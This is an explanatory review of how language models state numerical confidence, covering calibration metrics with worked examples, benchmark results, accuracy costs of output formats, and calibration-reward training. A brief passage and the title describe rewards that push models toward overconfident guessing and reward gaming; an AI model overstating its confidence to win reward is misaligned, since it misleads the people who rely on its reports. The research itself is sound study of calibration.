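# Requiring language models to state numerical confidence: cost to performance, transfer of calibration, and gaming of the reward

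## What does it mean to require a model to state its confidence?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. It answers questions the same way, and its wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. Developers and researchers therefore often require the model to give, with each answer, the probability that the answer is correct, usually as a percentage. This number is the model's stated confidence (many papers say "verbalized confidence"). The model writes it as text, like the rest of the response, and people have to measure whether it is at all related to how often the model is right.

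Requiring the number also changes the shape of the response. An instruction or output schema that fixes this shape is a format constraint, and it can be loose or strict. Here is the question "In which year did the Suez Canal open?" under three formats. (The right answer is 1869.)

| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Free text | The Suez Canal opened in 1869, after about ten years of digging. |
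| Percentage on the last line | The Suez Canal opened in 1869, after about ten years of digging. Confidence: 85% |
| Tagged fields | reasoning: Digging began in 1859 and took about ten years. answer: 1869. confidence: 0.85 (each part between its own opening and closing tag) |

A model can express doubt in free text by writing "probably" or declining to answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares hedging words, abstention and numeric scores as separate expressions of uncertainty. A person can interpret "probably", but a program that decides which answers to accept needs a value it can compare with a threshold. Requiring a percentage on the last line provides that value without constraining the rest of the response. Tagged fields also separate the reasoning, the answer and the number, which suits automatic scoring but gives the model more ways to get the format wrong.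 A missing tag can leave the scorer with nothing to read.

### Why people ask for the number

Most uses of stated confidence involve treating doubtful answers differently from safe ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones: a system can pass a difficult query to a stronger model, withhold the answer, ask a human to review it, or spend more computation on it. If a company sends every answer with confidence below 70% to a member of staff, for example, it saves work only if the answers above 70% are more reliable than those below.

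Stated confidence can also be used to weight votes. A common way to improve accuracy is to run the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested weighting each run by its stated confidence. An answer's score is the sum of the confidences of the runs that gave it, divided by the sum over all runs. Suppose two runs give the correct answer, 1869, at 60% and 50%, and a third gives 1859 at 90%. A plain count gives 1869 a score of two thirds, while the weighted score is 110/200, or 55%. Weighting lowers the correct answer's score here because the wrong run had the highest stated confidence.

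Finally, evaluators ask for the number to score it, since a benchmark that records only whether answers are right or wrong cannot show whether a model stated low confidence in the answers it got wrong.

An alternative to asking a model for its confidence is to use the probabilities it computes for every candidate before writing each token (a word or part of a word). People outside the company often can't do this, because many commercial models are available only through interfaces that return text and withhold the probabilities. Even where the probabilities are available, they measure how likely a token is to follow the text before it, rather than how likely a claim is to be true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the words before it but the claim is false. Token probabilities are also split between different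 wordings of the same answer, so "1869" and "November 1869" each receive only part of the probability for that answer.

Training adds a further difficulty. Developers commonly adjust chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that this pushes a model to put as much probability as it can on its most likely answer, whatever the true odds are. Without access to a model's probabilities, one can sample many responses and count how often they agree, but that multiplies the computation needed for every question. A stated number requires only one response and works with any model that follows instructions.

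### Three measures compared on three models

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single answer given with 70% confidence cannot confirm or refute it.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A states 60% confidence every time. Model B states 90% on 50 of the questions and gets 45 of those right. It states 30% on the other 50 and gets 15 right.

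Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Model A states 60% confidence in every answer, and 60% of its answers are correct. Model B states 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 30% in another 50, of which 15 are correct. Every gap is zero, so both models have an ECE of 0.

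The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.4² = 0.16 on each of its 60 right answers and 0.6² = 0.36 on each of its 40 wrong ones, for an average of 0.24. On the 50 questions where Model B is confident, it scores 0.01 on each of the 45 right answers and 0.81 on each of the five wrong ones. On the other 50, it scores 0.49 on each of the 15 right answers and 0.09 on each of the 35 wrong ones. Its average is 0.15.

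AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence numbers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For Model A every comparison is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Model B has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and 750 are ties, so AUROC is (1,575 + 375)/2,400, or 0.81.

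Model C gives the same answers as Model B but states 100% confidence wherever B states 90%, and 80% wherever B states 30%.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 100% or 80% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

A model that states the same confidence for every answer can look perfectly calibrated, but that number doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Someone who wants to send the doubtful half of Model A's answers to a human therefore can't pick them out. With Model B, the same person can review the 50 answers at 30% and accept the other 50, which are 90% accurate. Model C scores far worse than Model A on both ECE and Brier score, but it is more useful for this purpose because its lower number, 80%, still marks the answers that tend to be wrong. Anyone with a few hundred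 graded answers could discover that the answers marked 80% are right only 30% of the time and relabel them, but relabelling can't help with Model A because all its answers have the same number.

The Brier score reflects both kinds of fault. A model with accuracy *a* that always states *a* scores *a*(1 − *a*), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B improves on this by 0.09 because it separates good answers from bad. Model C separates them equally well but scores 0.13 worse than Model B because it states the wrong values. *a*(1 − *a*) is a useful baseline for published Brier scores, since a model that does worse would have done better by always stating its average accuracy.

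Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on how the evaluator groups the predictions. The Brier score needs no groups. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. This property also makes it attractive as a training reward.

None of these measures reflects how good the answers are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time, which gives it a calibration error of zero. A model that always states 0% but is always right has the largest possible calibration error.

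### What ordinary training rewards

Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or correctness-only training, which uses questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to a question, and the program compares each final answer with a reference, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An update then changes the model's weights to make higher-reward responses more likely, and the process repeats over many questions. An answer with a 20% chance of being right averages a reward of 0.2, while "I don't know" receives 0, so guessing never scores lower on average than abstaining. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so a right answer receives 1 and a wrong answer receives 0 whether the stated confidence is 55% or 99%. Such training can make a model more accurate, but the reward does nothing to correct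 overstated confidence.

### The findings of 2023

Early results on stated confidence looked encouraging. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models of the day, on trivia questions, on science exam questions and on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. They compared the stated number with the model's own probability for its answer, which they had to estimate from ten samples because the interfaces did not reveal it. On the trivia questions GPT-3.5's calibration error was 0.144 with the sampled probabilities and 0.071 with stated confidence. It fell to 0.047 when the prompt asked for four candidate answers with a probability for each. On TruthfulQA the same three figures were 0.442, 0.383 and 0.199. (Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, so the values do not compare directly with those in other papers.)

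The stated number was better calibrated than the model's underlying probabilities, though it was still far off on the misconception questions. Those probabilities were also a fairly weak baseline, because RLHF tends to make them less well calibrated.

Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested five models, including GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 2, on arithmetic, commonsense, symbolic, legal and ethical questions. Stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of 5, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating how people express confidence. On a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy at each level of confidence was much lower than the number stated. Better prompts could reduce the calibration error considerably, but separating right answers from wrong ones remained hard. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.522 for methods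 that used only the model's text and 0.605 for methods with access to its internals, both too low to be much use for deciding which answers to check.

The two papers are more consistent than their titles suggest, because a model that states 80% to 100% confidence on nearly everything will seem well calibrated on questions it mostly gets right and badly overconfident on questions it mostly gets wrong, even if it states the same numbers in both cases.

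### A confidence line in practice

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a difficult benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects, requires models to state their confidence. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in January 2025, and *Nature* published the journal version a year later as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) prints the full evaluation prompt, which requires an explanation, an answer and a confidence, each on its own labelled line. The third line is for "your confidence score between 0% and 100% for your answer". A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then judges the answer against the key and extracts the confidence score.

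The judge's instructions require it to enter 100 if a response has no confidence score. A model that omits its confidence is therefore counted as completely certain, which adds to its calibration error on a benchmark where most answers are wrong. When ConfidenceBench cannot parse a response, it records a random answer at 25% confidence, the chance level for four options. Neither choice is unreasonable, but both record a formatting failure as a confidence level that the model never stated.

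HLE reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. This measure squares the gap in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root of the average, so large gaps count more than they do in ECE. At launch, the eight models in the main results had accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4% and calibration errors between 73% and 89%.

These launch figures somewhat overstate the problem because of how the questions were selected. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if every model in a test panel had failed it. A perfectly calibrated model that states 70% confidence on 1,000 questions would get 700 right. If only the 300 it missed were kept, it would show 70% confidence and no correct answers. Four of the eight models in the launch results (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) were in that panel.

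Errors in the answer key also inflate measured calibration error. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the whole benchmark, which left 668 questions unchanged, 1,143 repaired and 689 marked as uncertain. On the text-only questions, calibration error after the repairs fell from 40 to 32 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from 45 to 36 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and from 56 to 49 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the key marked wrong, but most of the calibration error remained after the repairs.

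### How overconfident are current models?

Newer models have lower calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), but they also get far more questions right, and that alone brings the error down. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have an RMS error of about 100 minus its accuracy. The last column of the table gives this figure for several entries on Scale Labs' HLE leaderboard, which carries an update notice dated September 17, 2026.

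| Entry | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 54.8 | 39 | 45.2 |
| Second place | 46.5 | 20 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 55.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets 46% of the questions right and is barely better calibrated than a model that claims certainty every time. The second-place model has almost the same accuracy and less than half the calibration error, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the gap. Gemini's calibration error of 39 looks much better than GPT-4o's 89, but it is only about six points lower than if Gemini had always claimed certainty, while GPT-4o's was eight points lower by the same measure.

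The best models do much better on easier questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four groups: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there (such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day). The prompt asked for an answer and a whole-number probability in a structured record, and each model answered the full set three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103, with accuracies of 76.0% and 82.7% respectively. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

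A model that states its average accuracy *a* for every answer scores *a*(1 − *a*). Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 0.18 this way and did better, so its stated confidence carries information about individual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.213, when stating its average accuracy every time would have given it 0.212, so its varying numbers were no more useful than that constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.247 it would have got from a constant. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%.

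Not every model was overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four groups, and on the unknowable questions the better models tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that. The benchmark is small and one person wrote all the questions, so the exact ranking deserves little weight, but the gap between the best and worst scores is too large for these limitations to explain.

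Small models are worse calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), when asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Like Model A, they give almost the same number every time, but theirs is poorly calibrated. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the average confidence implied by the token probabilities for the same answers. Google's Gemma-3-4B got 15.7% of its answers right, with an ECE of 0.783 for the stated number and 0.497 for the token probabilities. The stated number was therefore the worse guide for this model, whereas Tian and colleagues had found it the better guide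 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* describes the overconfidence as dependent on the task rather than as a fixed property of a model.

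## Does asking for a number make the answers worse?

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the accuracy of 30 models on eight classification tasks with and without a request for a number, and found no difference. The answers were single letters, though, and the request might still reduce accuracy on longer answers, such as mathematical solutions. The evidence for longer answers is indirect and comes from experiments that required the whole response to be in a machine-readable format. This requirement greatly reduced accuracy for some models but did not reduce it for others.

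### The same questions with and without the request

The 30 models come from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, and all are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Sixteen are base models, trained only to continue text, and 14 are instruction-tuned, trained further to follow requests. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing and picking out a humorous misspelling of a film title.

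In one condition, the prompt asked for an option letter followed by a score from 0 to 10 and forbade any explanation. In the other, it asked for only the letter. The base models also saw two solved examples in each prompt, with a score after each answer only in the first condition. Zhang and colleagues tested two wordings of the request on the base models.

They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, because the tasks had different numbers of options. With *K* options, the rescaled value is (accuracy − 1/*K*)/(1 − 1/*K*), so 55% on a four-option task becomes 0.40. They also recorded the probability each model computed internally for its chosen option, and the ECE of that probability. In each cell below, the first number is with the confidence request and the second is without it.

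| Models and prompt | Rescaled accuracy | Internal probability of the chosen option | ECE of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, first wording | 0.405 / 0.405 | 0.569 / 0.617 | 0.140 / 0.122 |
| Base, second wording | 0.413 / 0.405 | 0.596 / 0.617 | 0.129 / 0.122 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.367 / 0.370 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 0.286 / 0.294 |

None of the accuracy differences is statistically significant. Asking for a number lowered the base models' internal probabilities by two to five percentage points, which is more than chance would explain, and with the first wording it made those probabilities slightly worse calibrated. Nothing changed significantly in the instruction-tuned models.

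A non-significant difference doesn't prove that no accuracy was lost. The test statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 for the accuracy comparisons in the last two rows, or two to three percentage points on a four-option task. A large average loss is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

The order of the output also made a loss of accuracy unlikely. The model wrote its answer letter before the confidence score, so the score couldn't influence the answer. Only the instruction and the examples could, and there was no written reasoning for them to disrupt.

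Two details of the design limit the result further. For the instruction-tuned models, Zhang and colleagues replaced the whole prompt instead of just deleting the request for confidence. The prompt with the request is a long set of rules, including one to pick the closest option when unsure, while the other is a single sentence about the answer format. The request and the other rules could in principle have had opposite effects that cancelled out. They also cut the five largest task sets to 200 random questions each, but this is a minor worry because the typical estimate from 200 questions was off by less than 0.03 when they checked it against larger pools.

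The example scores in the prompt affected how well the models performed. Before the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried different example scores on three of the eight tasks with three model families. For the base models, accuracy tended to be higher when the two example scores were close together but not identical. The choice of scores also changed the confidence that the models stated. Zhang and colleagues chose 5 and 6 for one wording and 4 and 5 for the other, partly because those values gave good accuracy. The confidence prompts in the table had therefore already been tuned somewhat, and a developer who adds example scores without testing them could see a loss that the table doesn't show.

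A smaller experiment tested OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1 nano on the same eight tasks. A plain vote over 16 responses per question, without asking for confidence, was right 73.1% of the time. A vote weighted by the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, was right 78.3% of the time. Any harm from asking for confidence was smaller than the benefit of weighting the votes, but the experiment didn't measure the two effects separately.

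Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with written reasoning or on the leading commercial models. The studies of structured output cover both, but none of their formats contains a confidence field.

### What a full schema costs

Structured output is text that a program can parse reliably. JSON puts each piece of the response in a named field inside braces, XML puts it between tags, and YAML puts it on labelled, indented lines. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared these formats with free text on small models of that period. The schema had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer.

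On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 76.6% in free text to 49.3% in JSON. LLaMA 3 8B fell from 74.7% to 48.9% and Claude 3 Haiku from 86.5% to 23.4%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors were not the main reason for such losses. That holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose JSON was almost always valid, but it is doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku, which had the biggest loss, because 60% of its JSON responses to these problems had parsing errors.

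The order of the fields also mattered. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 1.8% right in JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON, compared with 56.7% in free text. In JSON mode it always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it had to answer before working anything out.

On classification tasks, the formats often helped. Given a patient's details and 49 possible diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right one 41.6% of the time in free text, 60.3% with a JSON instruction and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode reduces selection errors by narrowing the possible answers.

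*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten newer models, using competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). It tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, again with separate fields for reasoning and the answer. In some runs, the prompt only described the format. In others, restricted decoding also enforced it by blocking any token that would break the format. The table gives each model's average accuracy in free text and the change in percentage points. The models had no separate thinking phase in these runs.

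| Model | Free text (%) | Format in the prompt only | With restricted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
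| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models (the first six rows) lost accuracy on average. Of the four commercial models, only GPT-5 nano lost accuracy from the prompt alone. The exception under restricted decoding was GPT-5.4 nano, which handled JSON well but did very badly when software forced it to write XML or LaTeX. In those formats, it tended to fill the answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem, instead of an answer. Lee and colleagues think its structured-output training covered JSON and didn't carry over to other formats.

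*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested a much heavier schema. Its instructions run to 1,774 characters and require separate fields for the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with its verification, and the final answer. On 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 88.7% in JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, GPT-4o from 56.2% to 44.0%, and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. On the easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

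Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both studies, losing 36 points in one and gaining slightly in the other. The size of the schema and the space allowed for the answer explain much of the contradiction. Fan also ran lighter schemas on the same hard problems and got these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Step-by-step text | Answer field only | Light schema | Medium schema | Heavy schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
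| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

The light schema has a single field for reasoning, much like the schemas of Lee and colleagues, and it did not lower Haiku's performance. GPT-4o fell to 17% because its format had only an answer field, with no room for reasoning. The losses on the right of the table have a different cause.

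The table's 93% for Sonnet with the heavy schema is doubtful. When Fan reran that test later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its other scores held steady. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's system. That may be right, but a drop that occurs only with the heavy schema is hard to distinguish from a format effect, and it weakens the claim that strong models handle such schemas without difficulty.

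For a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, the losses were small and uncertain. With JSON, its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems and by 4.0 points on GPQA Diamond. Neither drop is statistically significant alone. The pooled result is significant, but Fan labels that analysis exploratory and post hoc. On 500 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the difference was 0.2 points.

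### Why a format can interfere with reasoning

In open-weight models, Lee and colleagues found that the format instruction lowered accuracy more than restricted decoding did, though restricted decoding had long been suspected as the main cause. Restricted decoding blocks certain tokens, which forces a model to use its next choice, and repeated substitutions can lead it away from the text it would otherwise have written. To measure this effect, they kept the prompt fixed and switched the blocking on and off. The format instruction alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6. Blocking also raised the share of responses in a valid format from 56% to 92% without improving accuracy, so failure to follow the format doesn't explain the loss either.

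These models do much of their reasoning by writing out intermediate steps, and a required format changes how much they write. Across about 110,000 pairs of responses to the same question, 71% of the structured responses were shorter than the free-text ones. About a quarter of the answers that were right in free text were wrong in the structured version. That share was lowest when the two responses were about equally long, and it exceeded 40% when the format had shortened or lengthened the response the most. Some of these reversals would have occurred anyway, because each model answered only once per question at a setting that makes its output vary. The link with length is also only a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that the format causes errors by changing the reasoning.

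Fan proposes that models have limited capacity, and that keeping track of brackets, field order and quotation marks uses some of the capacity they need for the problem. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of long instructions, Fan wrote a 1,280-character prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 80.7% with it and GPT-4o mini 53.7%. Both scores are about eight points below the plain step-by-step prompt and far above the JSON result. Long instructions lowered scores on their own, and the JSON format lowered them further, by a larger amount.

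Much of Haiku's loss came from a limit on response length. The first runs allowed 2,048 tokens per response, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit that limit. When Fan raised it to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, within five points of its step-by-step score. GPT-4o mini never reached the original limit, and its accuracy barely changed with the higher one (34% to 36%), so its loss must have another cause. Competition for capacity is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it doesn't examine the model's internal workings. Fan also acknowledges that the heavier schemas are longer, are more deeply nested and have more fields, so the experiment can't show which property causes the harm.

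If models score lower because they reason and format at the same time, reasoning first should help. Fan asked the models to solve the problem in ordinary language and then convert the solution to JSON. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, compared with 54.3% when it did both together and 89.0% without JSON. GPT-4o mini scored 56.7% in two steps, 37.4% doing both together and 59.6% without JSON. Separating the steps recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini.

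Lee and colleagues split the work into two calls and mentioned the format only in the second. Across 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, accuracy rose significantly in 42 and fell significantly in two. They got similar gains within one call by switching on a thinking phase, in which the model writes a long private draft before its visible response. On MATH-500, each model had lost an average of five to ten points without thinking, and lost at most three with it. Thinking was less reliable than using two calls, with accuracy falling significantly in 11 of the 72 combinations.

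Both methods work because the model's reasoning is already in the text it is continuing when it starts on the required format, so filling the answer field is mostly copying. The thinking drafts were about as long with a required format as without one, and under 3% of their sentences mentioned formatting. The second call takes more time and roughly twice the tokens.

### From a schema to a single number

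A percentage on the last line demands much less of the model than any of these schemas. The model writes it after it has finished reasoning and given its answer. The percentage adds only a few tokens, so the model is unlikely to run out of space unless the prompt also asks for a written analysis of the uncertainty.

The instruction is still in the prompt from the start, and Lee and colleagues found that most of the harm comes from the prompt. Their evidence on length suggests that an instruction is likely to matter if it makes the model reason less or differently. "Give your confidence as a percentage after your answer" is unlikely to do either. "Reply only with an answer and a confidence score" rules out visible reasoning, so a model without a thinking phase could fail in the same way as GPT-4o did when it had only an answer field. The word "only" would be the cause, since the same loss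 would occur if the prompt asked for only the answer and no number.

This distinction also helps to interpret the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Their prompts ruled out explanations in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm from suppressed reasoning. The result therefore applies to adding a number to an answer that would have been short anyway, not to introducing a number and a terse format together, which is easy to do by accident.

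Tagged fields for reasoning, answer and confidence are closer to the schemas in the structured-output studies. Fan's light schema caused a loss of at most 0.7 points in any of the four commercial models tested. But the equally simple schemas of Lee and colleagues lowered the average accuracy of every open-weight model by one to seven points, even before decoding was restricted. Someone who runs a small open-weight model and wants tagged output should expect some loss of accuracy, though most of it would come from putting the reasoning into a field, and little from the confidence field. On this evidence, the loss is smallest when the model reasons in free text or in a thinking phase and gives the answer and the number at the end. The Humanity's Last Exam prompt uses this order.

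These are inferences from related experiments. The missing test would start with a prompt that asks for an explanation and an answer, and compare accuracy on hard problems with and without an added line asking for a percentage. Until someone runs it on long reasoning, asking for a number could still turn out to lower accuracy by a point or two, or to raise it slightly.

### When a program can't read the response

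A format can also make answers look worse than they are. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Five small models averaged 79.6% accuracy with prompts that led to short answers. When the prompt asked them to think step by step and put the letter on the last line, their measured accuracy dropped to 14.2%, below the 25% that guessing would give. The scoring program looked for the answer at the start of the response and found "Let" or "The". A better method of extracting answers from the same responses raised measured accuracy to 75.5%.

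The same kind of error inflated the first measurements by Lee and colleagues. The average drop in accuracy on MATH-500 was 10.1 points with an automatic answer extractor, but 6.6 with a language model as judge, which could recognise a correct answer inside unfamiliar markup. If accuracy falls after a confidence line is added to a prompt, the scorer may be extracting the percentage as the answer, which is worth checking first.

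Models also sometimes fail to give a readable number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports how often a program could extract a confidence from the responses of small open-weight models. Each model first answered a question, then received a follow-up request for a decimal between 0 and 1, with the reply limited to eight tokens. The follow-up could not affect accuracy because the answer was already complete. The table shows the share of responses without a readable confidence for Mistral 7B Instruct, with 500 questions in each cell. The columns are three wordings of the original question, all followed by the same confidence request.

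| Task | Plain instruction first | Instruction reordered | No explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 99.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 95.4% | 65.4% | 0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 99.4% | 63.4% | 0.6% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 79.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 57.6% | 0.4% | 4.8% |

Mistral was the worst case, but changing the wording of the question took it from almost no readable numbers to almost all of them. Under the plain instruction, asking for a percentage instead of a decimal helped, but still left 67.6% of the sentiment responses and 90% of the news responses without a readable value. Among the other main models, Phi-4-mini gave no readable number in 24.4% of its MMLU-Pro responses under one wording. These rates come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and a very tight token limit,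 so they are a poor guide to how larger models respond when a line in the main prompt asks for their confidence.

Dropping the unreadable responses and computing calibration from the rest is safe only if the dropped responses resemble the others. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and would state 90% confidence on all of them. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 points. Now suppose it gives a readable number with 54 of the right answers but only 16 of the wrong ones, perhaps because it rambles on questions it can't solve. Among the 70 readable responses, 77% are right, and the gap shrinks to 13 points. The model seems much better calibrated because its confidence is more often unreadable when its answer is wrong.

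Fan's results show how much such a selection can distort measured accuracy. Haiku ran out of tokens in 49 responses, and 45 of those were wrong. The schema had no confidence field, but if it had ended with one, those 49 responses would have been missing the number. An evaluator who discarded them would have kept about half the questions and measured an accuracy of more than 90%, compared with about 52% on the full set.

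To limit this bias, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* excludes from its calibration averages any combination of model, task and prompt wording in which fewer than 80% of the responses have a readable number. On MMLU-Pro, moving that threshold to 70% or 90% changed each model's average overconfidence by at most 0.02. The threshold can't remove the bias entirely, because up to a fifth of the responses in an included combination can still lack a readable number. Models are also hard to compare, because each may fail to give a readable number on different questions. A published calibration error is therefore hard to interpret unless the share of responses with a readable number is also reported for each model, task and prompt wording.

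## Does training a model to state calibrated confidence lower its accuracy?

Training a model to state calibrated confidence probably lowers its accuracy a little, though the size of the loss is disputed. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a reward that scores both the answer and the stated confidence, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of correctness-only training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used the same reward formula and measured losses of three to five points. They argue that accuracy and calibration require conflicting changes to a model, but their proof omits a term that can reverse this conclusion, so their measurements deserve more weight than the argument.

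### How RLCR works

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1, each in its own tags. In the main experiment, they prompt the model to list specific doubts without trying to fix the answer. The answer comes before the analysis, so the analysis can't change it.

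A program then checks the answer and computes the reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The first term is the correctness-only reward, and the second is the squared error that the Brier score averages.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
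| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |

A separate format reward encourages the model to include all four parts in the right order. Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

The training algorithm is a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes 32 responses to each question, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average. It then makes every token in a response more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below. Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Damani and colleagues left out this division because it might hinder learning from extreme miscalibration.

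The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both of the necessary paragraphs, a third had only one and a third had neither, so low confidence was appropriate for many of them.

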